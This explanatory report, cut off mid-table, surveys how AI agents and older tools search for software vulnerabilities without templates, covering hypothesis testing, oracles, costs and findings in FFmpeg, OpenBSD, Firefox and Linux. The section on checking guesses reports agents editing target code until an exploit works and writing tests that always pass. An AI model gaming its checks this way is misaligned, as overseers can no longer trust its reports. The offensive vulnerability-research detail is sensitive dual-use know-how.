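# How AI systems search for new attacks without exploit templates

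## What does it mean to search for an attack without a template?

Computer systems have rules about who may, for example, read a file, open an account or run a program. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the designers meant to prevent. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, guidance from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the term more broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Faulty code, a careless setting or an unexpected interaction between two systems can create a vulnerability.

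Suppose that one model of electronic hotel lock springs open when someone inserts any card and lifts the handle at the same time. The fault in the lock is a vulnerability, and the card-and-handle procedure that takes advantage of it is an exploit. The fault is a zero-day as long as the manufacturer doesn't know about it, because the manufacturer has had zero days to fix it. It becomes an N-day once the manufacturer announces it and starts shipping a repaired lock, but it remains dangerous in every hotel that hasn't yet replaced its locks.

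Usage of "zero-day" varies. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's attacks, counts a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers used it before a public patch existed. CERT/CC avoids the term in its guidance on disclosure. The broader sense, a flaw unknown to those responsible for fixing it, fits this subject better because a search can find a flaw that no attacker has used.

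An exploit template is a stored description of a known attack, and it works only on the kind of target it was written for. Searching without a template means examining an unfamiliar system, guessing which part of it might be vulnerable, and testing that guess.

### How older tools search

The simplest security tools rely on knowledge of earlier attacks. An attack signature, as AMU Edge's *Cybersecurity Terms and Definitions* explains, is a distinctive pattern for matching against attacks that somebody has already identified. Collections such as Metasploit and Exploit-DB store public exploit code, which a tester can run against a matching target. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) worked with 304,028 records published since 2018 in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities for *SoK*, a systematic review of what language models can do in vulnerability research. The catalogue is large,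 but it includes only flaws that somebody has already found.

Rule-based analysers can also flag code that nobody has examined. They read a program without running it. Some look for patterns that programmers know to be dangerous, and others follow data from an outsider through the program to see where it ends up. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, point out that this kind of analysis over-approximates, meaning that it covers behaviour the running program may never show, which leads to false alarms. It also depends on someone having written the rule, and some flaws are hard to describe in a rule. When a permission check is missing, for instance, there is no code to match, and only the logic of the particular application shows that a check is needed.

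Fuzzers don't use rules about bad code. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs, keeps altering them and checks for crashes. Many fuzzers also favour inputs that make the program execute code no earlier input had reached. They can still miss bugs that very few inputs trigger. Suppose a program runs a faulty line only if a 32-bit number in its input, multiplied by 3 and increased by 7, equals 1,000. A random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of hitting the one right value.

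Symbolic execution solves the same problem with algebra. The tool treats the input as an unknown x, collects the conditions that must hold to reach the faulty line, here 3x + 7 = 1,000, and passes them to a constraint solver, which returns x = 331. The difficulty is the number of paths through a program, which doubles with each independent yes-or-no branch, so thirty branches in a row give more than a billion paths. Bajaj and colleagues write that symbolic execution is precise but does not scale as fuzzing does, though fuzzing may miss paths.

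Some flaws give a fuzzer no signal to follow. Bajaj and colleagues describe one in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that remained from January 2022 to March 2026 despite continuous fuzzing and several rounds of human review. It appears only when two tasks, one sending data and the other changing the network configuration, overlap within a very short window. Until they overlap, no new code runs, so nothing guides the fuzzer toward the flaw.

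### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Full automation came before language models. In August 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking tournament between machines, in Las Vegas. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) describes seven systems competing for almost ten hours on custom software that nobody had analysed before and in which the organisers had hidden bugs. Each machine had to find and patch flaws in the software it defended and look for weaknesses in its opponents' software. DARPA illustrated the need for such automation with Heartbleed, a flaw that had existed in many of the world's systems for nearly two and a half years before its discovery in 2014. By then it had left an estimated half a million secure servers open to theft.

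The winner was Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, which took the $2 million first prize after an overnight audit of the scores (DARPA, 2016). In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, the company's head, Brumley (2018), attributes 67% of the bugs Mayhem found to fuzzing and 33% to symbolic execution. The split understates how much the methods depended on each other, since the symbolic tool often reached a promising region of the code and passed it to the fuzzer, which then found the bug. In a separate study, also without replaying stored attacks, Mayhem spent about five minutes on each of the 37,391 programs available in the Debian version of Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that would give an attacker a command line on the machine, at $21 per exploit.

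Mayhem then entered the human tournament at the DEF CON conference. Mike Walker, who ran the Challenge for DARPA, had said that any finish above last would be shocking. Mayhem finished last of fifteen teams, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, although it was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. It did not need a stored exploit, but Brumley says it looked only for the kinds of vulnerability its makers had programmed it to look for, a limit that speed could not make up for.

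### What an agent adds

An agent is a language model that plans and acts through tools, such as reading files and running programs. It states a guess about why a particular target might fail and chooses a test to check it. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes an agent forming this guess from local evidence, such as a dangerous operation, a suspicious flow of data or a missing input check, and then confirming or abandoning it. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) contrasts agents with classifiers, an earlier use of machine learning that only labels a fixed fragment of code.

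Unlike a fixed rule, an agent searching without a template can revise a wrong guess after a test. Bajaj and colleagues had an agent examine the built-in software of a Bluetooth device. The code contained blank encryption keys, and the agent reported an encryption flaw. When the researchers insisted on validation, captured radio traffic showed that the device was not using encryption at all and that its configuration never activated the suspect code. The agent revised its report. A rule against blank keys would have flagged the same lines and stopped there. However, the agent corrected itself only after people demanded a test, and the same researchers found that simply asking an agent to point out flaws in such software produced guesses that were often spurious.

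The older tools are still used in this kind of search, often for testing. For the Linux flaw, an agent linked the functions that send data with those that change the configuration, and directed the fuzzer to focus on them until a crash occurred.

A stated reason also matters after an attack has worked. If testers keep only the successful attack and it later fails, they cannot tell whether the weakness has gone or the attack merely no longer fits. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about tests of AI coding agents, but it holds for software generally. Mao and colleagues therefore record why the attack succeeds, the condition it needs and the evidence that would refute the explanation.

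Such a search still draws on a great deal of prior knowledge. Models are trained on decades of vulnerability reports, and Ptacek (2026), a veteran of the field, argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that a leading model encodes every documented bug class before anyone gives it instructions. Willison (2026) summarizes the argument as baked-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force. This knowledge is more general than a template. The fact that programs sometimes keep using memory they have already released could apply to any program, whereas a template fits one flaw in one product. In their review, Lbath and colleagues credit a system with discovery only if nobody pointed it to a candidate.

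Some cases fall in between. In the SafeLibs project, Bajaj and colleagues used agents to rewrite 24 widely used software libraries in a safer programming language, then had agents check the new versions using details of the old libraries' bugs. One pass found an average of several reintroduced flaws per library. The agents knew which bugs to look for, but had to recognise them in code that no longer resembled the original.

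### Why no list of attacks can be complete

*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, a 2017 paper by the security researcher Thomas Dullien, gives a reason to doubt that a large enough library of templates would make the search unnecessary. Dullien treats every program as an attempt to make a general-purpose computer behave like a machine the developer has in mind, which has certain states and certain permitted moves between them. The computer can be in far more states than the intended machine. A vulnerability is a way to push the computer into a state that corresponds to nothing in the design, which Dullien calls a weird state.

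The program may continue past that point, applying its ordinary operations to data they were never meant for. Each further input from the attacker then works as an instruction to a computer that nobody intended to build. This unintended computer is called a "weird machine", a term that Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces to a 2009 talk. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks a security rule.

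If that is right, exploits are programs, and a list of them can no more be complete than a list of all the programs for an ordinary computer. Dullien thinks a single vulnerability probably allows infinitely many exploits that reach the same goal by different means. Listing the weird states instead does not help much, because their number and arrangement depend on the details of the code and on where the attacker gets in, and nobody knows them in advance. Experts regularly misjudge them, and much of the field believed that attackers could not use a certain memory error in the Apache web server, or random bit flips caused by failing hardware, until someone exploited them.

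The argument does not cover every program, and Dullien proves this with a toy server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets and returns a secret to whoever sends its password. The security rule is that an attacker who sends n messages should obtain someone else's secret with a probability of at most n/2³², the chance of guessing a 32-bit password in n tries. Dullien then lets the attacker stop the program at any moment and flip one bit of memory, outside a few protected cells. One flip is enough to steal a secret if the programmer has stored the pairs as a chain of linked records. If the pairs are in a plain table, the flip brings no significant advantage, because an attacker who cannot flip bits can achieve the same results with at most 10,000 extra steps. Some small programs therefore have no exploit of this sort. Dullien regards such safety as the exception for complex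 software when the attacker has time to prepare.

### Four degrees of novelty

Attacks found without a template can differ widely in how new they are. The ordering below, from least to most novel, is this report's own.

The least novel kind of find is a new instance of a known kind of flaw. An agent run by Bajaj and colleagues found one in the kernel that Apple's operating systems share. According to a comment in the code, a memory buffer should be reused if it was large enough, but the check beneath the comment tested for the reverse, so data could spill past the buffer's end. Apple shipped the mistake in September 2023 and fixed it in March 2026. The flaw was previously unknown, but it was an overflow, a type of error programmers have known about for decades. The term "zero-day" describes who knows about a flaw, not how original it is, and most zero-days seem to be of this sort. Charrier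 and colleagues tracked 90 that attackers used in 2025, about 35% of them memory errors, and judged the year's flaws to be mainly familiar and widespread problems.

The next case is a new combination of known steps. Ptacek recalls that outsiders could run code on a server using the web framework Rails by chaining three long-standing details of how it handled incoming data. Exploiting the Linux flaw also required a combination. Claude Opus 4.6, a model well behind the strongest of late 2026, spent two days trying and failing to turn the crash into a working attack. A human expert then saw that an unrelated part of the networking code could help, and the agent completed most of the remaining work with some further guidance.

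A new technique is a new way of programming weird machines, and it can work against many different flaws. In return-oriented programming, for example, the attacker strings together fragments of the target's own code instead of supplying new code. Dullien describes its appearance in academic research as a re-invention, since practitioners seldom publish what they know. Claims that a technique is new are therefore hard to check, because practitioners may already have been using it before it appeared in the literature.

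The highest degree is a new kind of flaw that nobody had thought to look for. Brumley gives the example of timing attacks, in which the time a system takes to answer reveals something about a secret. He says people invent such classes, and machines then search the world's software for them. A researcher whom Ptacek consulted in 2026 held a similar view, expecting agents to find zero-days in everything, but only as variations on documented themes. Such variations could still do plenty of damage. Ptacek writes that in his fifteen years of finding vulnerabilities for a living, the findings with the most impact tended to be the boring ones.

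## How does a model form, test and revise an attack hypothesis?

The search runs as a loop. An agent chooses a part of the target, reads it, guesses how it might fail and works out what it would see if the guess were right. It then runs a test and, depending on the result, revises the guess, drops it or reports a vulnerability.

*Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* follows OpenAI's coding agent Codex through one pass of this loop. The target was ua-parser-js, a library that websites use to recognise a visitor's browser and device. By turn 7, Codex had found where the library reads a device name from the visitor's request and matches it against a text pattern. Matching takes disproportionately longer as certain inputs grow, so an outsider who sent a very long device name might tie up the server. In turn 9, Codex worked out that the name reached the pattern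 and began checking whether anything limited the name's length. In turn 13, it found that the library's length limit applied only to a different request header. If so, a long device name should take far longer to match than a short one. Codex tested this in turn 16, saw the slow match and reported the flaw in turn 18.

Bajaj and colleagues found that most of the hypotheses their agents formed about Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware, were false. Anyone building such a system has to decide which hypotheses to test and how to rule out the false ones with little effort.

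### Choosing where to look

A large program contains far more code than one agent can read closely. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple scaffold Anthropic used to divide up the work. Anthropic put the target program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection. It then gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program". In almost every case, the model worked from there without further human help.

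Before searching for bugs, the model scores every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting ones. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that parses raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. Agents then work through the files from highest score to lowest. Each concentrates on a different file, so many can run at once without repeatedly reporting the same bug.

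Other groups also divide the work by type of flaw. For Apple's kernel, Bajaj and colleagues paired each module they wanted to examine with each class of bug, so one agent might look for overflows in a module while another looked for uses of released memory there. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes the internet infrastructure company's own system, in which agents first map a codebase and write a threat model for it. They start with about ten standard classes of attack and can invent others that suit the code. Each hunting agent then takes one class. If it notices something suspicious outside its assignment, it starts a sibling agent to investigate and continues its own work. Siblings account for about 9% of the tasks.

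### From a suspicion to a prediction

What an agent reads first affects the hypotheses it forms. Windows driver makers seldom publish source code, so Bajaj and colleagues gave their agents code that a tool had reconstructed from the compiled program. Without further guidance, the agents fixated on patterns common in reconstructed code and sometimes ignored the driver's purpose. They formed more abstract hypotheses when the researchers asked them to identify the driver's features first and guess what could go wrong with them before reading how the code implemented them. The agents also made better guesses when functions and variables had meaningful names, so the researchers had a model rename them.

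A suspicion also has to become precise enough to test. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) illustrates this with a toy program that reads a message made up of a mode byte, a length byte and some content. If the mode is 1 and the message contains as many bytes of content as the length byte claims, the program copies that many bytes into a space with room for eight. The suspicion that a long message will overflow the space is therefore too vague. A testable hypothesis has to specify mode 1, a length above eight and at least that much content. The shortest message that should cause the overflow has eleven bytes, two for the header and nine for the content.

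The evidence for a hypothesis is often spread across several places, and the agent has to put it together. In this case, an agent that read only the copying function would miss the conditions for reaching it. If the agent read only the function's caller, it might mistake the length check for protection, although the check ensures only that there is enough content to copy and doesn't test whether the destination has room for it.

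Cloudflare also requires an agent to state who the attacker is and which boundary or assumption the flaw breaks before it may file a finding. The company introduced this rule to prevent empty findings, such as a report that somebody with permission to write to a database can write to it.

### A worked example: the FFmpeg flaw

FFmpeg is a library for encoding and decoding video and images, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. It is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, and researchers have published papers on how to fuzz libraries like it. Mythos Preview still found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a popular video format.

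H.264 divides each video frame into slices, each a run of 16-by-16-pixel blocks. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighboring block, but it should use them only if both blocks belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table that records the slice number for each block position.

Each entry has 16 bits, so it can hold any number from 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the whole table with 65,535, which means "no slice owns this position yet". The slice numbers come from a separate 32-bit counter, which FFmpeg does not cap. Real video uses only a few slices per frame, so the counter stays far below 65,535 and the mismatch does no harm.

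Suppose somebody builds a frame with 65,536 slices. Numbering starts at 0, so the last slice is number 65,535. When the decoder processes a block of this slice at the edge of the picture, it looks up the entry for the position beside the block. That position is only padding, and its entry is still 65,535. This matches the current slice's number, so the decoder treats the padding as a neighbouring block in the same slice. It then writes outside the memory set aside for the picture, and the program crashes.

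Carlini and colleagues explain the flaw without printing the agent's notes, so exactly how the agent found it is not public. Filling a table with a special value to mark empty entries is standard, and a counter without an upper bound is unremarkable. But the code is safe only if no real slice is ever numbered 65,535, and the agent had to question that assumption. To find the flaw, a reader has to ask what would stop the counter from reaching that number, look for a limit and notice that there isn't one. If the hypothesis is right, a frame with 65,535 slices should decode normally, and a frame with one more should cause a memory error.

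Random inputs would hardly ever test this prediction. A fuzzer typically alters ordinary files, and here it would have to accumulate tens of thousands of usable slices in a single frame. If each slice has its own block, as in a well-formed file, the picture must measure at least 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, about twice as many pixels as a 4K film. Random changes are much more likely to damage a file than to add another valid slice. Feedback about newly executed code would not help much either, because the thousandth slice runs largely the same code as the tenth, so the fuzzer gets no signal that it is getting closer.

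The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. It is not critical, because an attacker can write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to build a working exploit from that. Their several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and also revealed other flaws.

A similar unstated assumption lay behind a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Part of its networking code was safe as long as a number from an incoming message could not be both below one position in a data stream and above a later one. But the code used 32-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after reaching their maximum, and compared them by subtracting one from the other. If the number was roughly two billion away from the real positions, both comparisons came out true and the system crashed.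 Outsiders could send such a number because the code lacked a range check.

### Checking whether a guess is true

An oracle is an automatic check that shows the agent whether an attempt succeeded. AddressSanitizer, a tool that builds extra checks into a test version of a program, is a very good oracle for memory errors. When the program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, the tool stops it and reports where the error happened. According to Carlini and colleagues, such tools perfectly separate real memory bugs from invented ones. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them proved real.

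An oracle can be useful even if it returns very little information. In the main experiments of *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, the agent sends a test file to a server, which runs the target program on it in an isolated container. After 10 to 30 seconds, the server reports whether the file triggered an error and how many distinct errors the agent has triggered so far. If the count has gone up, the agent has found a new error. If the file triggered an error but the count stayed the same, the agent has hit a known error again and should move on.

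A positive result shows that the error is real in the test version, but not that an attacker could reach the same code in a deployed product or do anything useful there. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the hypothesis may be right and the test file badly made. The agent then has to judge whether to improve the file or give up.

Some flaws that don't cause a crash still have a measurable symptom, such as the slow matching in ua-parser-js, but logic flaws often have none. Carlini and colleagues define logic flaws as a gap between what the code does and what its specification or security model requires. A program that lets the wrong person log in still runs normally, so no general-purpose tool can detect the flaw. The researchers report that Mythos Preview reliably distinguished what code was meant to do from what it did, but that they could not confirm logic flaws with the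 near-perfect reliability they had for memory errors.

Bajaj and colleagues' agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, each with a proof of concept that the agents had run against a local copy. Another round of automated checking removed about half the reports, and the researchers still found many false positives when they reviewed the rest by hand. In one case, a workflow could expose the login details of several critical applications, but only a developer who already had access to the organisation's credentials could start it. In another, an agent reported that one user could reach another's data through a third-party application. The attempt may well have worked, but the two users were supposed to share that data.

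An agent can write its own oracle for a logic flaw, for instance a test that fails if one customer can read another customer's orders. Bajaj and colleagues consider this a promising use of agents, because the rules differ between applications and nobody has time to write them all by hand. However, each rule the agent writes is a guess about what the designers intended. If the guess is wrong, as with the shared data, the test will seem to confirm a vulnerability that does not exist.

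Agents can also invalidate their own tests. Cloudflare reports that they will edit the target's source code until an exploit works and then report the bug they created, or write a test that passes whatever the program does. Its system therefore runs every proof of concept against an untouched copy of the code. An ordinary script then checks that the files named in the report exist. Next, a separate agent, which is not allowed to file findings of its own, tries to disprove the finding. A different model judges the surviving reports. Anthropic's scaffold has a simpler last step, in which a fresh agent reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting. This also removes real bugs that affect hardly anyone.

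Sometimes the agent cannot run the obvious test. Running arbitrary Windows drivers in a test environment is hard, so Bajaj and colleagues used symbolic execution instead, limited to three layers of function calls to keep it manageable. It ruled out many hypotheses that had overlooked a safety check elsewhere in the code, but it rarely confirmed that a specific input would trigger the flaw. For the Bluetooth device in the same study, the agent asked the researchers to buy a radio sniffer and recommended brands and models. Another agent had to write its own version of one side of a network protocol to show that a flaw in Apple's kernel, more than a decade old, was real. Cloudflare's agents can request missing tools and test environments through a shared wishlist, which they have written to 25,472 times across 128 code repositories.

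### Revising a guess and remembering the failures

When a test fails, the agent in Bajaj and colleagues' workflow may discard the hypothesis or gather more evidence and test it again. In one case, a fuzzer had crashed the Linux kernel through the timing flaw described earlier, but the crash report did not make the cause obvious or give a reliable way to reproduce the crash. The agent guessed that two tasks were interfering with each other and wrote a program to trigger the interference. The agent failed many times but confirmed the cause within several hours, without human help.

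Long searches can fill a language model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Cloudflare found that this happened after about an hour, and that agents then lost track of bugs they had been following. The company now stores the state of the search in a database and limits each agent to less than a quarter of its context window.

Niels Provos, a security researcher, described another solution on the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. His system keeps a journal that agents can add entries to but not remove them from. A coordinating agent reads the journal, but never the target's code, and decides which specialist agent to send in next. Each specialist starts with an empty context window and catches up by reading the journal and other saved files. Old hypotheses stay on record with the reasons for dropping them, so a later agent need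 not repeat a test that has already failed.

Provos tried an early version on the OpenBSD flaw, which he knew well because he had added the faulty code himself in 1998. The agent identified the bug by reading the code, but the container could not start OpenBSD, so its report included no proof. Provos then steered another model toward a smaller test, which ran only the suspect function on a huge range of inputs. Within seconds, this test narrowed the trigger to a difference of two sequence numbers out of about 4.3 billion. After that, he had the model test a complete OpenBSD system, which crashed as predicted. The workflow now runs such tests by itself, moving from a single function to several connected components and then the whole system, and stops when it has enough proof.

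The experiment is weaker evidence about the start of the loop, because Provos pointed the system at code he knew was faulty and the agent did not have to choose where to look. Later runs of the improved workflow did find unknown flaws in other software. They cost about $30 or $150 per run, depending on the model.

### Where the effort goes

*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* timed the loop in 300 runs by Qwen3.8-Flash, an open-weight model searching for vulnerabilities in open-source projects. A second agent labelled each step as forming a hypothesis, verifying one or doing something else. Verifying hypotheses took 73.8% of the running time and forming them took 7.3%. On average, verifying a hypothesis took 11.1 times as long as forming one.

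The agents formed 9,551 hypotheses (about 32 per run) and began to verify 7,301 of them (about 24 per run). They abandoned 63% of these attempts and reached a conclusion on the rest, about nine per run. Some of the abandoned hypotheses may have been right, since the agents stopped before refuting them.

These figures come from a single model, which also did the labelling. The researchers counted any step that could have been either forming or verifying as verifying, so the 73.8% is an upper bound. Stronger models may well divide their time differently. But even if the true ratio of verifying to forming were half as large, verification would still take up most of the effort.

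Lu and Chen divide the work differently. They counted the tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, in 200 runs by four agents, each of which had to find and trigger a flaw in a real program from a given entry point. Finding and understanding code used 43.1% of the tokens, and reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it used another 17.3%.

The studies disagree partly because they categorize work differently. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* counts following data through the code as verification if the agent does it to check a guess, while Lu and Chen put much of this reading under understanding or reasoning. The boundary is hard to draw. When Lu and Chen reviewed their labels and moved such reading from understanding to reasoning, the share for reasoning rose from 4.8% to 17.3%. The studies also use different units, which matters because a program can take a long time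 to run but use few tokens. Together, the studies suggest that much of the effort of verification goes into reading and thinking, and only part of it into running tests.

Lu and Chen divided the blame for each of the 67 failed runs among the obstacles they could identify in it. Problems with reasoning about the flaw and its trigger accounted for 40% of the total, understanding the code for 28%, and building and submitting the test input for less than 4%. In 38 runs they saw no sign that the agent had ever run a test input and got a result, and all 38 failed.

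### What judgement, checks and computing each buy

An agent that can't verify every hypothesis can find more vulnerabilities by ranking its hypotheses well. Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort, and that forming a hypothesis takes 1 unit and verifying one takes 11. It can form 12 hypotheses and verify 8 of them (12 + 88 = 100). Suppose also that 2 of the 12 are real vulnerabilities and that every verification gives the right answer. If the agent picks 8 at random, it finds 2 × 8/12 = 1.33 real vulnerabilities on average, with a 42% chance of finding both and a 9% chance of finding neither. If it ranks its hypotheses well enough to put both real ones among the 8, it finds both.

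An agent that chooses at random which hypotheses to test gains nothing from forming the four extra ones. It could form only 8, verify them all for 96 units, and get the same average of 1.33. Forming more hypotheses than it can test helps only if the agent has some idea which are promising.

The table compares this starting point with three improvements, on the assumption that one hypothesis in six is always real.

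| Search | Formed | Verified | Real flaws found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, random choice | 12 | 8 | 1.33 |
| 100 units, good ranking | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| 100 units, checks at half price | 15 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 200 units, random choice | 24 | 16 | 2.67 |

Abandoned attempts would lower these numbers. If the agent abandoned 63% of its verifications, at the same rate for real flaws as for false ones, the average in the first row would fall from 1.33 to about 0.5.

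Better judgement reduces the effort spent on false hypotheses. With a perfect ranking, the agent would find both real flaws in its first two attempts, using 34 units, but it would not know that it could stop. Real rankings are much less reliable. Lu and Chen tested Revelio, a tool that analyses a file and gives the agent a ranked list of hypotheses. With Revelio, Codex solved all ten tasks instead of eight, while another agent, Cybench, solved two instead of five. Each agent had only one run per task, so chance may account for some of these differences. But the lists often concerned a different flaw or left out conditions that the agent needed to know.

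When checks take less effort, the agent can test more of its guesses, so ranking them matters less. In the third row of the table, it can test all of them. Oracles for memory errors and small tests of single functions both reduce the effort. Checking a logic flaw may take hours of a human reviewer's time, which is probably one reason why so many of the best-documented finds are memory errors. A defender can also make checking harder, for example with decoys that waste verification effort.

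More computing power allows more attempts, which helps even when nobody knows which attempt will succeed. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000. Cloudflare found that a single run catches only about half the bugs that several runs catch together, and that the bugs a single run catches tend to be simpler. Further runs kept finding new bugs.

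In the table, doubling the budget doubles the findings only because the extra hypotheses are as good as the first twelve. Money spent on a poor scaffold may achieve very little. In Lu and Chen's tests, two agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the same ten tasks. OpenCode solved all ten for $8.58 in total, while Cybench solved five for $49.34, perhaps because Cybench simply cut off older parts of its history and had to work out the same things again.

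## What have such searches found in real software?

A count of vulnerabilities is hard to interpret without knowing the target, how much people helped, what the search cost and its precision (the share of reported findings that prove to be real). Few published accounts give all four.

### The first finds

Google's Big Sleep agent was reporting zero-days in real code as early as 2024. Lbath and colleagues count it among the first agents that could plan a whole search themselves. By October 2026, Google had sent 87 of the agent's reports to software maintainers outside the company, who had fixed 82 of the flaws. Maintainers seldom fix a flaw that does not exist, so at least 94% of the reports were probably right. That figure covers only the reports Google chose to send, and the agent may have flagged many other suspected flaws.

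Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes a 2025 experiment with a much simpler setup. He gave OpenAI's o3 model part of the Linux code for sharing files over a network. The model had no tools, so it could read the code but not run it. Heelan had already found one flaw by hand, in which the code used memory after releasing it, and he wanted to know whether o3 could find it too. Given about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. It reported no bug in 66 runs, and nearly all the others produced false alarms.

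Heelan then gave the model about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. But another of its reports described a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, in the code for logging off. It arises when one connection ends a session that a second connection is still using. Heelan puts the ratio of real findings to noise at about 1 to 50.

Heelan did much of the work himself. He selected the code, told the model which type of flaw to look for, explained what the program does and who might attack it, and read the reports. He learned from some of them that the fix he had proposed for the first flaw was not enough.

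DARPA returned to automated hacking with its AI Cyber Challenge, and by 2025 the entrants' systems were finding and patching flaws in open-source projects. The organisers had planted vulnerabilities in the code, so they could count how many each system missed, which is impossible in an ordinary search. But a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one a programmer left by accident, and Lbath and colleagues treat results on such purpose-built targets only as supporting evidence.

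An agent called XBOW searched real targets for flaws without human help. It sent 1,060 reports through HackerOne, a platform where organisations reward outsiders for reporting flaws. By June 2025 the organisations had closed 886 of the reports and judged roughly 640 of those (72%) genuine. They had good reason to be strict because a genuine report can cost them money.

### Firefox, and what counts as a find

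In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks searching the Firefox browser's code for flaws. It reported its first after twenty minutes, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. By the time three Anthropic researchers had checked and submitted that flaw, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each report first. The model eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files.

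All 112 bugs that Anthropic reported were real, but only 22 counted as vulnerabilities, so the search's precision was 100% for bugs and about 20% for vulnerabilities. Even so, Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

Opus 4.6 was much worse at turning the flaws into attacks. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits. Both worked only in a test version of Firefox without its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which it announced a month later, the model produced a working exploit 181 times.

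### Claude Mythos Preview

In a larger comparison, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause from 1 to 5. A grade of 5 means an attacker can take complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused only one crash above grade 2, while Mythos Preview caused grade 5 crashes in ten fully patched programs.

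Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider without an account full control of a server, with no human help beyond the prompts. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel turned up flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layers of protection blocked every attempt to exploit them. The model did manage to give an ordinary Linux user full control, and in nearly a dozen cases it had to combine two to four flaws to do so.

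Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic had extrapolated this from just 198 manual reviews. In 89% of those reviews, outside experts gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

Much larger counts followed in late May. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and identified 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic and six outside firms had assessed 1,752 of the high or critical issues. Lbath and colleagues report that 90.6% of those, or about 1,587, were confirmed as real flaws.

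This is a far better basis than 198 reviews, and the precision is high for code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. But the reviewers had assessed only 28% of the severe findings. If they began with the clearest reports, the other 4,450 may contain a higher proportion of false alarms. Confirmed flaws may also be less serious than they were first rated.

Other organisations have used the model on their own code. Mozilla found and patched more than 270 Firefox flaws with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Cloudflare tested it on more than 50 code repositories and found that it could combine minor flaws into more serious attacks (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic model can chain bugs into exploits, Cloudflare*).

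### Why the $50 flaw did not cost $50

Carlini and colleagues' thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but that figure understates the price of finding a serious vulnerability, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

An average run cost at most $20, so $50 would have bought two or three runs. If one run in a thousand finds a flaw like this, three runs have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. Someone who wants a realistic chance of finding one has to pay for the failed runs too, and the $20,000 includes them.

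Spending another $20,000 on a thousand more runs would not guarantee another such find. At the same rate of one success per thousand runs, the chance that all of them would fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. The rate is only a rough guess, since it comes from a single success. The original thousand runs also produced several dozen lesser findings at an average cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting the time people spent checking the findings.

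### Five attack chains

In an attack chain, each step uses one weakness to make the next step possible. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presents five attacks as chains, all by an unreleased research model. Their outcomes differ considerably.

| Target | What the attacker can do | What the attack requires |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Run a program outside the browser's sandbox | The victim opens a web page |
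| Safari | Read browsing history and cookies, and send requests to other sites as the victim | One click by the victim |
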